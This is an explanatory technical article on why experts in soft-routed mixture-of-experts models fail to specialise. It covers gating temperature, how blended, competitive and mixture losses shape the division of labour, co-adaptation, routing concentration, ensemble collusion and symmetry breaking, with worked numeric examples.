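# Why experts fail to specialise in soft-routed mixture-of-experts models

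## What is a soft-routed mixture of experts, and what would it mean for its experts to specialise?

A mixture of experts is a machine-learning model in which several sub-networks, called experts, run in parallel, and another, usually much smaller network, called the gate or router, sets how much each expert contributes to the output for a given input. The design dates from 1991, when *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, by Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, described systems of many separate networks, each learning to handle a subset of the training cases.

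Specialisation is attractive because each expert could handle its part of a task better than a single network that has to cover everything. In a model that forecasts electricity demand, for example, one expert might learn the daily cycle and another sudden jumps. Often, though, the experts are near-copies of one another after training, or fragments that give sensible answers only in combination.

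### Experts, gate and temperature

Write $f_i(x)$ for the output of expert $i$ on input $x$. The gate computes a score $s_i(x)$ for each of the $N$ experts, in the simplest case by multiplying the input by a learned matrix, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{\exp(s_i(x)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s_j(x)/\tau)}, \qquad y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(x)\, f_i(x).$$

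$\tau$ is the temperature. Most published formulas omit it, which is the same as setting it to 1. Dividing the scores by a smaller $\tau$ widens the gaps between them and so moves weight onto the expert with the highest score.

Suppose three experts return 10, 4 and −2 for some input, and the gate scores them 2, 1 and 0.

| Routing | Weights | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soft, τ = 10 | 0.367, 0.332, 0.301 | 4.40 |
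| Soft, τ = 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 7.45 |
| Soft, τ = 0.5 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 9.11 |
| Top-2, τ = 1 | 0.731, 0.269, 0 | 8.39 |
| Top-1 | 1, 0, 0 | 10 |

The experts and their scores are the same in every row. At a high temperature, the answer is close to 4, the mean of the three outputs. As the temperature falls, the answer rises towards 10, the output of the top-scoring expert. Soft routing never gives an expert zero weight, so the third expert contributes at every temperature, and training corrects it slightly whenever the answer is wrong.

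### Why language models went sparse and other models did not

Hard routing keeps only the highest-scoring expert, and top-k routing keeps the k highest-scoring experts. The gate sets the other experts' weights to zero and rescales the remaining weights. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts*, describe soft routing as smooth averaging over all the experts and top-k routing as localised selection.

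Selecting only some of the experts saves computation. A soft gate has to run every expert on every token (a word or piece of a word), whereas an expert with a weight of exactly zero can be skipped. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, used this in language models that each performed roughly 8 million multiply-and-add operations per word. With 4 experts, all always active, the model did about as well as ordinary networks that used the same amount of computation. With 4,096 experts, of which 4 ran for each word, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word) was 24% lower. A soft gate over that larger pool would have run about a thousand times as many experts per word.

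Expert pools are still large. *Tying the Loop* (2026), a paper on sharing experts between layers, lists 256 routed experts for DeepSeek-V3, 128 for Qwen3 and 384 for Kimi-K2. The larger of the two DeepSeek-V4 preview models (DeepSeek, 2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters and activates 49 billion of them, about 3%, for any one token. Soft routing over all its experts would be impractical at that scale.

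Selecting experts makes the gate harder to train. With top-1 routing, the single surviving weight is rescaled to 1 whatever the scores were, so a small change in the scores doesn't affect the output and the gate receives no gradient (the signal used to adjust parameters during training). Google's Switch Transformer avoids this by multiplying the chosen expert's output by its original softmax probability, which in the table above would give 6.65 instead of 10. Other models use noisier estimates of the missing gradient. Muqeeth, Liu and Raffel (2023), in *Soft Merging of Experts with Adaptive Routing*, suspect that these estimates are why models with learned discrete routing often do worse than ordinary networks with the same number of parameters, or than models that follow a hand-written routing rule.

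Many sparse models also cap the number of tokens each expert processes, to spread the work evenly over the hardware, and tokens above the cap go without an expert. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues, 2023) lists these dropped tokens among the main defects of sparse routing, along with unstable training and the difficulty of adding more experts. Soft routing drops no tokens, and every step is differentiable, so ordinary gradient descent trains the gate and experts together without gradient estimates.

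Soft routing therefore persists where experts are few or take little compute to run. *Mixture-of-Experts for Time Series Analysis* (Sun, Kudrat and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than two dozen forecasting and related models with soft gates, and weighs their smooth gradients against their redundant computation. *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes soft gates as a good match for LoRA experts, the small add-on modules with which developers adapt a finished language model to new tasks, because running all of them takes little compute. Related designs are used in deep reinforcement learning, where networks learn by trial and error (*Mixtures of Experts Unlock Parameter Scaling for Deep RL*, 2024), and in software that works out who spoke when in a recording (*Exploring Speaker Diarization with Mixture of Experts*, 2025).

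(The vocabulary varies. Both surveys write "dense" for a gate that gives every expert a weight, and Cai and colleagues keep "soft" for designs that merge experts or tokens.)

### Three things to average

The formula above averages expert outputs. Muqeeth and colleagues call this ensemble routing. Its gradients are exact, but it requires running all N experts.

A design that needs less computation averages the experts' parameters and runs the input once through the merged network. Muqeeth and colleagues call their version SMEAR. By their operation counts, it needs a little over an eighth of the computation of ensemble routing for a sequence of 128 tokens and 8 experts. The saving depends on the gate making one choice for the whole sequence, because merging again for every token would cancel it. Merging also requires all experts to share one architecture, and it can give a different result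 from averaging outputs. For example, two experts might have a single weight each, 1 and −1, and replace negative results with zero. On the input 1 they return 1 and 0, so an equal blend of their outputs is 0.5, but the merged expert has weight 0 and returns 0.

Soft MoE, designed by Puigcerver and colleagues, averages input tokens as well as expert outputs. The layer fills each expert's input slots with weighted averages of all the tokens in the sequence, runs the expert on those slots, and builds each output token as a weighted average of all the experts' results. The amount of compute depends mostly on the total number of slots, so adding experts without adding slots takes little extra compute. Cai and colleagues point out that this mixing is awkward for models that generate text one token at a time, because the later tokens do not exist yet. Since no expert receives a token by itself,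 *Beyond Parameter Count* (2024) raises the question of whether the design rules out specialisation altogether.

### What specialised experts would look like

Experts have specialised when they compute usefully different functions and the gate gives each one more weight on the inputs it handles best. Both conditions are necessary, because a gate that ignores the input produces a fixed weighted average of the experts, however different they are, and varying the weights has no effect if the experts are interchangeable.

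He and colleagues bound how much a division of labour can reduce error when each expert returns its own constant for every input. A fixed average of constants is another constant, so for a curve on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds $L$, the worst-case error is $L/2$. If a top-k gate chooses among $M$ such experts, the error is at most $L/(2\lfloor M/k \rfloor)$, which with 16 experts and 2 active is an eighth of $L/2$. The bound shows no improvement for soft routing, where $k = M$, but only because the bound is loose there. An older theorem that they cite shows that a softmax gate with unrestricted scores and enough constant experts can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. Soft routing can therefore express a division of labour, but this doesn't show that training will find one.

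In a toy example with two experts, the input $x$ is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 and the target is $|x|$. Each expert can fit only a straight line, and the gate's output depends only on the sign of $x$. One line cannot fit the V shape of the target, but two can if expert 1 learns $x$, expert 2 learns $-x$, and the gate sends positive inputs to expert 1 and negative inputs to expert 2.

| Outcome | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Gate weights when x is positive | Blend at x = 0.6 | Expert 1 alone at x = 0.6 |
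| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialised | x | −x | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.588 | 0.6 |
| Under-specialised | 0.5 | 0.5 | any | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Co-adapted | 2x | −2x | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Routing concentration | 0.5 | wherever it started | 0.99, 0.01 | about 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the specialised and co-adapted rows the weights swap places when $x$ is negative. Under routing concentration they stay as they are.

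### Four failures that share a name

Papers use "collapse" to mean several things. *GaP-MoE* (Jeong and Kim, 2026) traces how "representation collapse" first referred to the vectors that enter the router, and how later papers stretched it to cover experts that learn similar functions and routers that favour a few experts. The toy case distinguishes these three problems and a fourth that usually goes by other names.

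Under-specialisation means that the experts learn overlapping, generic functions. In the toy example, both experts have learned the best single line for the whole range, the flat line at 0.5. The mean squared error is 1/12, the same as one expert would achieve alone. The gate cannot reduce this error, because any weighting of two equal outputs gives the same blend. If the gate also weights the experts equally for every input, the model is in what theorists call the symmetric state. In real models, the experts usually differ somewhat but still overlap a great deal.

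Co-adaptation is harder to spot because the experts differ, the gate favours the sensible one on each side, and the blend is exactly right. At $x = 0.6$, it is $0.75 \times 1.2 - 0.25 \times 1.2 = 0.6$. Yet each expert overshoots by a factor of two, and only the other's output corrects the error. This arrangement has a lower blended loss (the error computed on the weighted average of the outputs) than the specialised one in the table, which has a small error from its 1% leakage. The defect shows when the mixture changes. Cooling the gate to a temperature of 0.25 after training changes the weights to 0.988 and 0.012, and the output at $x = 0.6$ jumps to 1.17.

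Ensembles, groups of networks whose predictions are averaged with fixed weights, have a similar problem. According to *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023), ensembles trained jointly on their averaged prediction generally do worse than ensembles whose members train separately, because joint training makes the members appear more diverse without making them usefully diverse. Showing that experts differ is therefore not enough to show that they have specialised.

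Routing concentration is a fault of the gate, which gives nearly all the weight to one expert (or a few, in larger models) whatever the input, so the others stop learning. Shazeer and colleagues observed that this happens because the favoured experts train faster, which makes the gate favour them more. In the toy, expert 2 receives 1% of each correction and barely moves from its random starting line, so expert 1 has to fit the whole V alone.

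A suppressed expert is also slow to recover. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, analyse an idealised, continuous version of training in which a softmax weight close to zero changes slowly even when the gradient favours it. With two experts and a steady advantage for the suppressed one, its recovery time is inversely proportional to its starting weight, so a weight ten times smaller takes roughly ten times as long to recover. A lopsided gate is not a fault in itself, though, because the specialised gate also puts 0.99 on one expert for any single input, but which expert it favours depends on the input. For the same reason, as Xu and colleagues note, the total load can be even across experts while the weights for each input are heavily concentrated.

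Hidden-state collapse happens before the experts process a token. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each token reaches the gate as a vector, and a common kind of gate scores each expert by taking the dot product of that vector with the expert's learned routing vector. Chi, Dong and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts* that the part of the gradient that flows back through the gate always moves the token vector along some combination of the routing vectors. These combinations span at most as many dimensions as there are experts, which was 32 in their model, while the token vectors had 768 dimensions. Their derivation allows any number of active experts, up to all of them, so it also applies to soft routing.

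With two experts, the pull is towards a plane. If the toy's inputs were such vectors, the positive ones would cluster around expert 1's routing vector. Inputs 0.3 and 0.9 would then be hard to tell apart, and expert 1 could not return the right value for both, however well its line was fitted. The result describes a tendency, because a second part of the gradient flows through the expert and is not restricted in this way.

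The question of why soft-routed experts fail to specialise is about under-specialisation and co-adaptation, the two cases in which all the experts can keep training without dividing the work between them. Routing concentration and hidden-state collapse matter as causes, because an expert that gets 1% of each correction cannot learn a speciality, and a gate that receives near-identical vectors has little basis for routing them differently. They can also be side effects of remedies. For example, lowering the temperature during training would discourage the 2x and −2x arrangement, which needs a substantial weight on both experts, but it would also bring the gate closer to the region where a suppressed expert takes longest to recover.

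## Why does training on an averaged output leave the division of labour open?

Jacobs and colleagues attributed the missing division of labour to the error that training minimises. When a single network learns several subtasks, corrections for one interfere with the others. Separate experts avoid this only if each correction changes the experts that handle the current case and leaves the rest alone. Two earlier systems, one by Hampshire and Waibel and one by Jacobs, Jordan and Barto, had experts and a gate but computed the loss on the experts' blended output. Jacobs and colleagues argued that this loss makes each expert's correction depend on the other experts' outputs, and they proposed two other losses.

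### Three losses for two experts

For one training case, let $t$ be the target, $f_i$ the output of expert $i$, $p_i$ its gate weight and $y = \sum_i p_i f_i$ the blend. The three losses are:

$$E_{\text{blend}} = (t - y)^2, \qquad E_{\text{comp}} = \sum_i p_i (t - f_i)^2, \qquad E_{\text{mix}} = -\log \sum_i p_i\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}(t - f_i)^2}.$$

The second, the competitive loss, is the average squared error the system would make if the gate picked one expert at random, with the weights as probabilities. The third, the mixture loss, treats each expert's output as the centre of a bell curve (a Gaussian with variance 1) and measures how probable the target is under the weighted sum of these curves.

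Training moves each output against the derivative of the loss. The derivatives are:

$$\frac{\partial E_{\text{blend}}}{\partial f_i} = -2p_i(t - y), \qquad \frac{\partial E_{\text{comp}}}{\partial f_i} = -2p_i(t - f_i), \qquad \frac{\partial E_{\text{mix}}}{\partial f_i} = -r_i(t - f_i),$$

$$r_i = \frac{p_i\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}(t - f_i)^2}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}(t - f_j)^2}}.$$

The factor $r_i$ is the responsibility of expert $i$, its share of the probability that the mixture gives to the target. The derivative of the blended loss contains the blend's error, while the other two derivatives contain the expert's own error.

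Suppose the target is 1 and two equally weighted experts return 0.8 and 1.6, so their blend is 1.2. Each push in the table is the negative of the derivative, so a positive push raises the output.

| Loss | Value | Push on expert 1 (output 0.8) | Push on expert 2 (output 1.6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blended | 0.04 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Competitive | 0.20 | +0.20 | −0.60 |
| Mixture | 0.097 | +0.11 | −0.28 |

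The blend is too high, so the blended loss lowers both outputs. This moves expert 2 closer to the target but moves expert 1, which was already too low, further away. Hinton drew this situation in *Mixtures of Experts*, a lecture from an introductory course on neural networks, under the heading "A picture of why averaging is bad". The other two losses push both experts towards 1.

Jacobs and colleagues explained the effect as a coupling through the residual, the part of the target that the other experts leave over. Expert 2 returns 1.6 and contributes half of that, 0.8, to the blend, so the blend reaches the target of 1 only if expert 1 returns 0.4. If expert 2 improves to 1.2, expert 1 must return 0.8 instead, although the input and target are the same. Under the competitive loss, the right value for expert 1 stays at 1. A change in expert 2 can still shift the gate's weights, but this changes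 only the size of the gradient on expert 1's output, not its direction.

The competitive loss has its own weakness early in training. While the weights are equal, it pushes each expert in proportion to its error, so the worst expert learns fastest and the best one slowest. The mixture loss pushes each expert in proportion to its error multiplied by its responsibility. In the example, the responsibilities are about 0.54 and 0.46, which are so close that expert 2 still gets the larger push. The two losses differ much more when the experts are far from the target. If the experts return 3 and 5, the competitive loss pushes expert 2 twice as hard as expert 1, whereas the mixture loss pushes expert 1 about 200 times as hard as expert 2.

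How far off an expert must be before its responsibility becomes small depends on the width of the bell curves. *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (Nowlan and Hinton, 1991) uses a standard deviation of 0.25. With that value instead of 1, the experts that output 0.8 and 1.6 would have responsibilities of 0.93 and 0.07.

The losses also train the gate differently. Jacobs and Jordan derived in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture* that, under the mixture loss, the push on each gate score is the responsibility minus the current weight, so the weights move towards the responsibilities. The blended loss also favours expert 1 at first, but only until the blend is right. With the outputs held at 0.8 and 1.6, the blend is exactly 1 at weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and every derivative, for the gate and for both experts, is zero. Training on this case then changes neither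 expert, though both are wrong. The competitive loss is still 0.12 at that point, and it continues to correct both outputs and to move weight to expert 1. This arithmetic explains the observation by Jacobs and colleagues that training on the blended loss tends to end with many experts in use for each case.

### Blended error is average error minus spread

An identity makes the freedom under the blended loss exact:

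$$\underbrace{(y - t)^2}_{0.04} = \underbrace{\sum_i p_i (f_i - t)^2}_{0.20} - \underbrace{\sum_i p_i (f_i - y)^2}_{0.16}.$$

The identity follows from writing $f_i - t$ as $(f_i - y) + (y - t)$, squaring it and taking the weighted average. The cross-term vanishes because the weighted deviations from a weighted mean sum to zero. Krogh and Vedelsby published the identity for ensembles in 1994, but it holds for any gate whose weights add up to one. The first term on the right is the competitive loss, and the second measures how widely the experts' outputs spread around the blend.

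*Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues, 2026) points out that the blended loss does not reward disagreement, despite the minus sign, because any extra spread at a fixed blend raises the average individual error by the same amount. Outputs of 0.4 and 2.0 have a spread of 0.64 and an average error of 0.68, while two outputs of 1.2 have no spread and an average error of 0.04. The blended loss is 0.04 for both pairs, as it is for 0.8 and 1.6.

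The blended loss therefore favours neither similarity nor difference between experts for its own sake. Adding offsets to the experts' outputs leaves the loss unchanged whenever the weighted sum of the offsets is zero. With $N$ experts, this gives $N - 1$ free directions for each number the model outputs on each input. The competitive loss doesn't have this freedom, because it rises when an offset moves an expert's output further from the target.

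Real experts cannot use all this freedom, because an expert's outputs on different inputs depend on the same parameters. Plenty can remain, though. In the earlier toy task, where two straight lines have to fit $|x|$, experts $ax$ and $-ax$ fit the target perfectly for every $a$ above 1, provided the favoured expert has a weight of $(1 + 1/a)/2$. The co-adapted pair $2x$ and $-2x$ is one of these solutions. The specialised pair $x$ and $-x$ lies at the end of the range and needs a weight of exactly 1, which a softmax gate never reaches. Averaged over all inputs, the losses are:

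| Outcome | Blended loss | Competitive loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specialised (x and −x, weights 0.99 and 0.01) | 0.0001 | 0.013 |
| Under-specialised (both 0.5) | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Co-adapted (2x and −2x, weights 0.75 and 0.25) | 0 | 1 |

The competitive loss puts the co-adapted pair last, behind even the two flat lines.

The blended loss penalises the flat lines here only because a single straight line cannot fit a V. If each expert were flexible enough to learn $|x|$ alone, two identical copies would have a blended loss of zero, and so would a clean split or a pair with cancelling errors. The competitive loss would penalise the cancelling errors but would also be zero for the copies, so competition alone puts little pressure on capable experts to differ.

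The loss on the blended output constrains only the blend. How the experts divide the work depends on the starting weights, the architecture and the optimiser. They may end up overlapping or co-adapted, so averaging does not necessarily make them alike.

### Ensembles trained on their average

An ensemble trained on its averaged output is a mixture with fixed, equal weights, so it shows the effect of averaging without a learned gate. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* adds a coefficient $\beta$ to the identity, making the loss the average individual error minus $\beta$ times the spread. Setting $\beta = 0$ trains every member separately, and $\beta = 1$ gives the blended loss.

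On four regression datasets, the spread stayed fairly low for most values of $\beta$ but rose steeply as $\beta$ approached 1, often far above the ensemble's squared error. Subtracting each member's constant bias, which does not change the average, removed about half the spread at $\beta = 1$, so much of the apparent diversity was fixed offsets that cancelled out. Dropping 20% to 60% of the members at test time raised the error sharply when $\beta$ was near 1 and barely changed it otherwise.

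In learner collusion, the paper's name for this pattern, members shift their predictions in opposing directions and the shifts cancel. This did not always reduce accuracy. On a dataset about Facebook posts, the test error hardly changed, apparently because one feature carried almost all the predictive information.

Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019), in *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble*, give a reason for the sudden rise. They mixed the two kinds of training in the same way and, for members with a single numerical output, calculated the curvature of the loss around a solution. In the direction that moves the average, the curvature does not depend on the mixture. In the directions that change only the disagreement between members, it is $1 - \beta$ times as large. This makes it a hundredth as large at $\beta = 0.99$ and zero at $\beta = 1$, where the loss no longer pulls disagreeing members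 back together.

A slight departure from full joint training can be enough to make an ensemble robust. Webb and colleagues trained 256 networks, each with four hidden units, to classify images of clothing. Full joint training made the ensemble accurate but brittle. With $\beta = 0.99$ it was just as accurate, and it stayed that accurate when more than half of the networks were dropped.

Whether joint training helps or hurts depends on how capable the members are. The tiny networks had an error of 16.3% when they trained separately, and 10.3% at $\beta = 0.95$, almost level with the 10.2% of one large network with the same number of parameters. No tiny network could do the task well alone, so cooperation paid off. Larger networks did worse under full joint training. For DenseNets, a type of image classifier, the error rates on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset were:

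| Training | 16 smaller networks | 8 medium networks | 4 larger networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate (β = 0) | 25.0% | 19.9% | 17.8% |
| Half and half (β = 0.5) | 23.5% | 20.0% | 18.8% |
| Joint (β = 1) | 29.6% | 25.7% | 22.1% |

In the jointly trained DenseNet ensembles, one member became accurate and the others stayed poor. The dominant member was always the one with the lowest error after three passes through the data. Webb and colleagues call this model dominance, and it resembles routing concentration but without a gate. Once one strong network fits the data, the average is nearly right and little error remains to train the others. The same can happen in a mixture when any one expert could handle most of the task.

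Özdogan and colleagues dispute that the joint objective causes such failures. They trained a network to recognise speech sounds from magnetic recordings of brain activity. The network scores each of 10 or 100 recordings of the same sound, and the loss applies to the averaged scores. With 100 recordings and 39 possible sounds, accuracy (averaged over the sounds) was 64.1%, compared with 11.3% when the network trained on single recordings and averaged its predictions only at test time. The network trained on the average made more extreme predictions for single recordings, as in colluding ensembles, but here the benefit carried over to new data. On recordings of imagined digits, training on the average did worse, with 41.8% accuracy compared with 52.6% for averaging afterwards.

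The successes show that a joint objective can work, but their setting removes much of the freedom that causes collusion. All the recordings pass through the same network and their order carries no information, so the network cannot give one recording a permanent offset and another the opposite one. Separate experts can learn such offsets because each has its own parameters.

### Averaging probabilities

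For classifiers, the loss depends on whether the model averages scores or probabilities. The ensembles of Webb and colleagues averaged raw scores before the softmax, which gives an identity like the one above but with a different measure of spread. If the model instead averages the members' probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the result, the loss is a mixture loss, and each member's correction is again weighted by its responsibility.

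Joint training still does worse than separate training after that change. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* reports results for eight architectures with averaged probabilities on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and separate training was more accurate for all eight. Five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.1% accuracy when trained separately and 62.7% when trained jointly. For five SqueezeNets, the figures were 56.3% and 42.7%.

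Lin, Frazier and colleagues (2026) proved in *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures* that the mixture loss also does not determine how equally weighted members divide a prediction. If a label depends on a coin toss, two members that each predict 50:50 give the same mixture as one member certain of heads and another certain of tails. Near the second arrangement, the gradient that would correct a wrongly committed member shrinks towards zero, however wrong that member is, because its responsibility for the cases it gets wrong is close to zero.

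Their experiments show members getting stuck this way. In a simulated classification task with eight members, 14 of 24 runs were in a poor arrangement after 200 units of training time, and 9 were still there after 1,000. Giving the members' individual losses a weight of 1% brought all 24 runs to the right arrangement within 10 units. In an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters for the language model Llama 3.2-3B, pure mixture training left one adapter with a responsibility below 0.01 on 75% of 10,042 test questions.

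Lin and colleagues attribute this to a failure of optimisation, whereas the collusion account attributes it to poor generalisation from the training data. Their evidence is that pure mixture training of another model, Qwen3-4B, reached a worse value of its own loss than the blended versions did, even on the training data. Both problems can occur, since a loss with many equivalent solutions can be hard to minimise and can also lead to solutions that generalise poorly. The result matters more for an ensemble, where a neglected member still votes on every question, than for a mixture with a trained gate. In such a mixture, an expert is supposed to have low responsibility for inputs that belong to others, and the gate can give it little weight on them.

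### The vowel experiment

Jacobs and colleagues tested the mixture loss on recordings of 75 speakers (men, women and children) saying words that begin with h and end with d. They represented each vowel by its first two formants, which are resonant frequencies of the vocal tract. The four vowels formed two pairs, [i] with [I] and [a] with [A], and the vowels within each pair overlapped. They trained the models on 50 speakers and tested them on the other 25.

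The experiment compared mixtures of 4 or 8 experts with ordinary networks that had one hidden layer of 6 or 12 units and about as many parameters. Each expert could separate classes only with a straight line. Every model learned by plain gradient descent, with one update per epoch (a pass through the training data), until its average squared error fell to 0.08. The results are averages over 25 runs of each model.

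| Model | Correct in training | Correct in test | Epochs to criterion | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 experts | 88% | 90% | 1,124 | 23 |
| 8 experts | 88% | 90% | 1,083 | 12 |
| Network, 6 hidden units | 88% | 90% | 2,209 | 83 |
| Network, 12 hidden units | 88% | 90% | 2,435 | 124 |

The mixtures trained in about half as many epochs but were no more accurate. Jacobs and colleagues attributed the identical scores to the data, in which small shifts in the class boundaries do not change which examples a model gets wrong.

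Jacobs and colleagues trained every mixture in the experiment on the mixture loss and compared these mixtures only with single networks, so the experiment does not compare the three losses. They say that the competitive loss works in practice and that the mixture loss performs better, but they give no figures. They report no mixture trained on the blended loss, so their case against blending rests on the derivatives.

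The experts did divide the work. In a run with eight experts, expert 5 separated [i] from [I], while experts 4 and 6 both separated [a] from [A], together approximating the slightly curved boundary with two lines. The other five ended with a weight of effectively zero on every case. Runs typically ended with only 2 or 3 active experts, whether they started with 4 or 8. Three straight lines were enough for the task, so leaving the other experts unused did not reduce accuracy, but adding experts did not produce a finer division of labour.

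Nowlan and Hinton found a similar pattern on a harder version, with ten vowels from 75 speakers. When the gate and the experts received only the formants, the mixtures misclassified 15.1% of vowels from new speakers, compared with 23.3% for single networks. Many experts ended with negligible weight, so the final mixture often had fewer than half its original effective parameters, which they give as part of the reason it generalised well. When the gate received the speaker's identity and the experts only the formants, the experts specialised by type of speaker. In a typical run, one expert handled 84% of the men and another 87% of the children, while the women were spread over several.

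A mixture can also match experts of different sizes to different subtasks. Jacobs and Jordan trained three experts on simulated images, sometimes to identify an object and sometimes to locate it. Two experts had hidden layers and one had none. In every simulation, the expert without a hidden layer learned to locate objects, which was the simpler task, and one of the larger experts learned to identify them. However, the gate received a signal that named the current task, so it could use that signal to separate the subtasks.

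Where the division is less obvious, the original method can do much worse. *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts* (2023) describes a mixture of five experts trained on 10,000 images of the ten handwritten digits. Two digits per expert would have been a natural split, but a few experts learned most of the task.

Even in the successful vowel runs, the experts did not divide the work at first. The gate began with equal weights on every case, so each expert received roughly equal amounts of error from all four vowels. All the experts' lines therefore moved towards the best position for a single expert handling every vowel. They separated only once some experts began to receive more error from one pair of vowels than from the other. Training on the mixture loss thus first drew the experts close to the symmetric state, and the division of labour depended on small differences that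 grew from there.

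## Why do experts that start alike stay alike, and when do they separate?

Gradient descent cannot separate experts that are exactly identical and equally weighted for every input. The experts in the vowel experiment came close to this symmetric state and then moved apart.

### No gradient leads out of the symmetric state

Under the blended loss, the push on the output of expert $i$ is $2p_i(t - y)$. In the symmetric state every weight is $1/N$, so every expert receives the same push. Identical experts turn the same push into the same change of parameters, and after the step they are still identical. The gate's gradient depends on how the blend responds to each score. At temperature 1, that response is

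$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_i} = p_i (f_i - y).$$

If all the experts return the same value, the blend equals that value, and the derivative with respect to each expert's gate score is zero. The gate therefore does not change, and the $N$ experts learn only what one expert would learn alone.

Neither the competitive loss nor the mixture loss separates identical experts that have equal gate weights. The experts make identical errors, so each loss gives them all the same gradient. The mixture loss updates the gate using the difference between the responsibilities and the gate weights, which is zero because both equal $1/N$.

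Experts stay exactly alike only if they start identical and the gate weights them equally on every input. If the experts are identical but the gate weights them differently on different inputs, the gate receives no gradient at first, but each expert's update weights the inputs differently, so the experts move apart on the first step. If the weights are equal but the experts differ, the gate starts learning at once. Real networks start from random parameters, which break both conditions slightly, so whether the experts separate depends on whether training magnifies or removes small differences.

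### Two groups and two constants

Suppose the inputs fall into two equally common groups, A with target +1 and B with target −1, and each of two experts can return only a constant. The best single constant is 0. If the experts start close together, say near 0.3, both move to 0 first.

Now give them a small difference. Expert 1 returns $d$ and expert 2 returns $-d$. In group A, the gate's score for expert 1 exceeds its score for expert 2 by $s$, and in group B it falls short by $s$. The difference between the two weights in group A is $\tanh(s/2)$, so the blend is $y = d\tanh(s/2)$ in group A and $-y$ in group B. Take half the mean squared error as the loss, let the gate learn a separate pair of scores for each group, and let $\eta$ be the experts' learning rate relative to the gate's. For very small steps, gradient descent gives

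$$s' = \frac{d}{2}(1-y)\,\mathrm{sech}^2\!\frac{s}{2}, \qquad d' = \frac{\eta}{2}(1-y)\tanh\frac{s}{2},$$

where the dash means the rate of change. Close to the symmetric state, these equations reduce to

$$s' = \frac{d}{2}, \qquad d' = \frac{\eta s}{4}.$$

The gate's contrast $s$ grows only at a rate proportional to the experts' contrast $d$, and $d$ grows only at a rate proportional to $s$, so together they grow exponentially at the rate $\sqrt{\eta/8}$. Experts can therefore separate from almost any start, but they do so slowly when the initial contrasts are small. At $\eta = 1$ the rate is 0.354, so a thousandfold increase takes about 20 units of time, and a millionfold increase takes 39.

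The loss barely changes in the meantime. At $s = d = 0.01$ the blend is only 0.00005 from zero, and the loss is 0.49995, compared with 0.5 in the symmetric state. Someone watching the loss curve would see a plateau and might stop training before the experts separate.

The symmetric state is a saddle point, so training moves away from it in some directions and towards it in others. If the gate initially favours the wrong expert in each group, so that $s$ and $d$ have opposite signs, each contrast shrinks the other. With $\eta = 1$, $s = 0.01$ and $d = -0.00707$, they cancel and training settles at symmetry. With any other ratio of $s$ to $d$, they don't cancel completely, and the remaining contrast eventually grows.

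Dividing one full equation by the other removes time and shows where training ends. If $d$ and $s$ start small, they follow the curve $d^2 = 2\eta\sinh^2(s/2)$ until $d\tanh(s/2) = 1$, when the blend is right.

| η (experts' rate ÷ gate's rate) | Time to grow 1,000-fold, gate's clock | Same, experts' clock | Experts end at | Weight on the favoured expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 195 | 2.0 | ±1.01 | 0.995 |
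| 0.1 | 62 | 6.2 | ±1.08 | 0.962 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | ±1.41 | 0.854 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 62 | ±2.24 | 0.724 |

All four runs reach zero loss, but the experts specialise cleanly only when the gate learns much faster than they do. When the experts learn ten times faster than the gate, they overshoot their targets by more than a factor of two and end up co-adapted. If the experts' learning rate stays fixed, a faster gate also breaks the symmetry sooner (third column).

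Under the other losses, experts start from the same symmetric point but separate at different speeds. With the competitive loss, the gate equation near symmetry is the same, but the expert equation becomes $d' = \eta(s/4 - d/2)$. The extra term, $-d/2$, pulls each expert back towards the average target while the gate weights the experts about equally. At $\eta = 1$ the growth rate falls to 0.183, about half the blended loss's rate. The competitive loss therefore slows the initial separation, although it prevents experts from ending training with errors that cancel, as the earlier comparison of the losses showed.

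For the mixture loss, the outcome depends on the width $\sigma$ of the bell curves:

$$s' = \frac{d}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad d' = \frac{\eta}{\sigma^2}\left[\frac{s}{4} + \left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2} - 1\right)\frac{d}{2}\right].$$

At $\sigma = 1$, which is also the standard deviation of the targets, these equations match those of the blended loss. With narrower curves, the term in $d$ is positive, so the experts separate even if the gate keeps weighting them equally, because an expert that is slightly closer to a target already gets more responsibility for it. With wider curves, the term is negative and pulls the experts together.

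### The error left over by a compromise

The toy case generalises to any two experts whose outputs are linear in their parameters, such as constants and straight lines. Let them return $f(x) + \delta(x)$ and $f(x) - \delta(x)$, let $s(x)$ be the gap between their scores, and let $R(x)$ be the error that the shared function $f$ leaves. For small $s$ and $\delta$ the blend is about $f + s\delta/2$, so the mean squared error changes by

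$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[R(x)\,s(x)\,\delta(x)\right].$$

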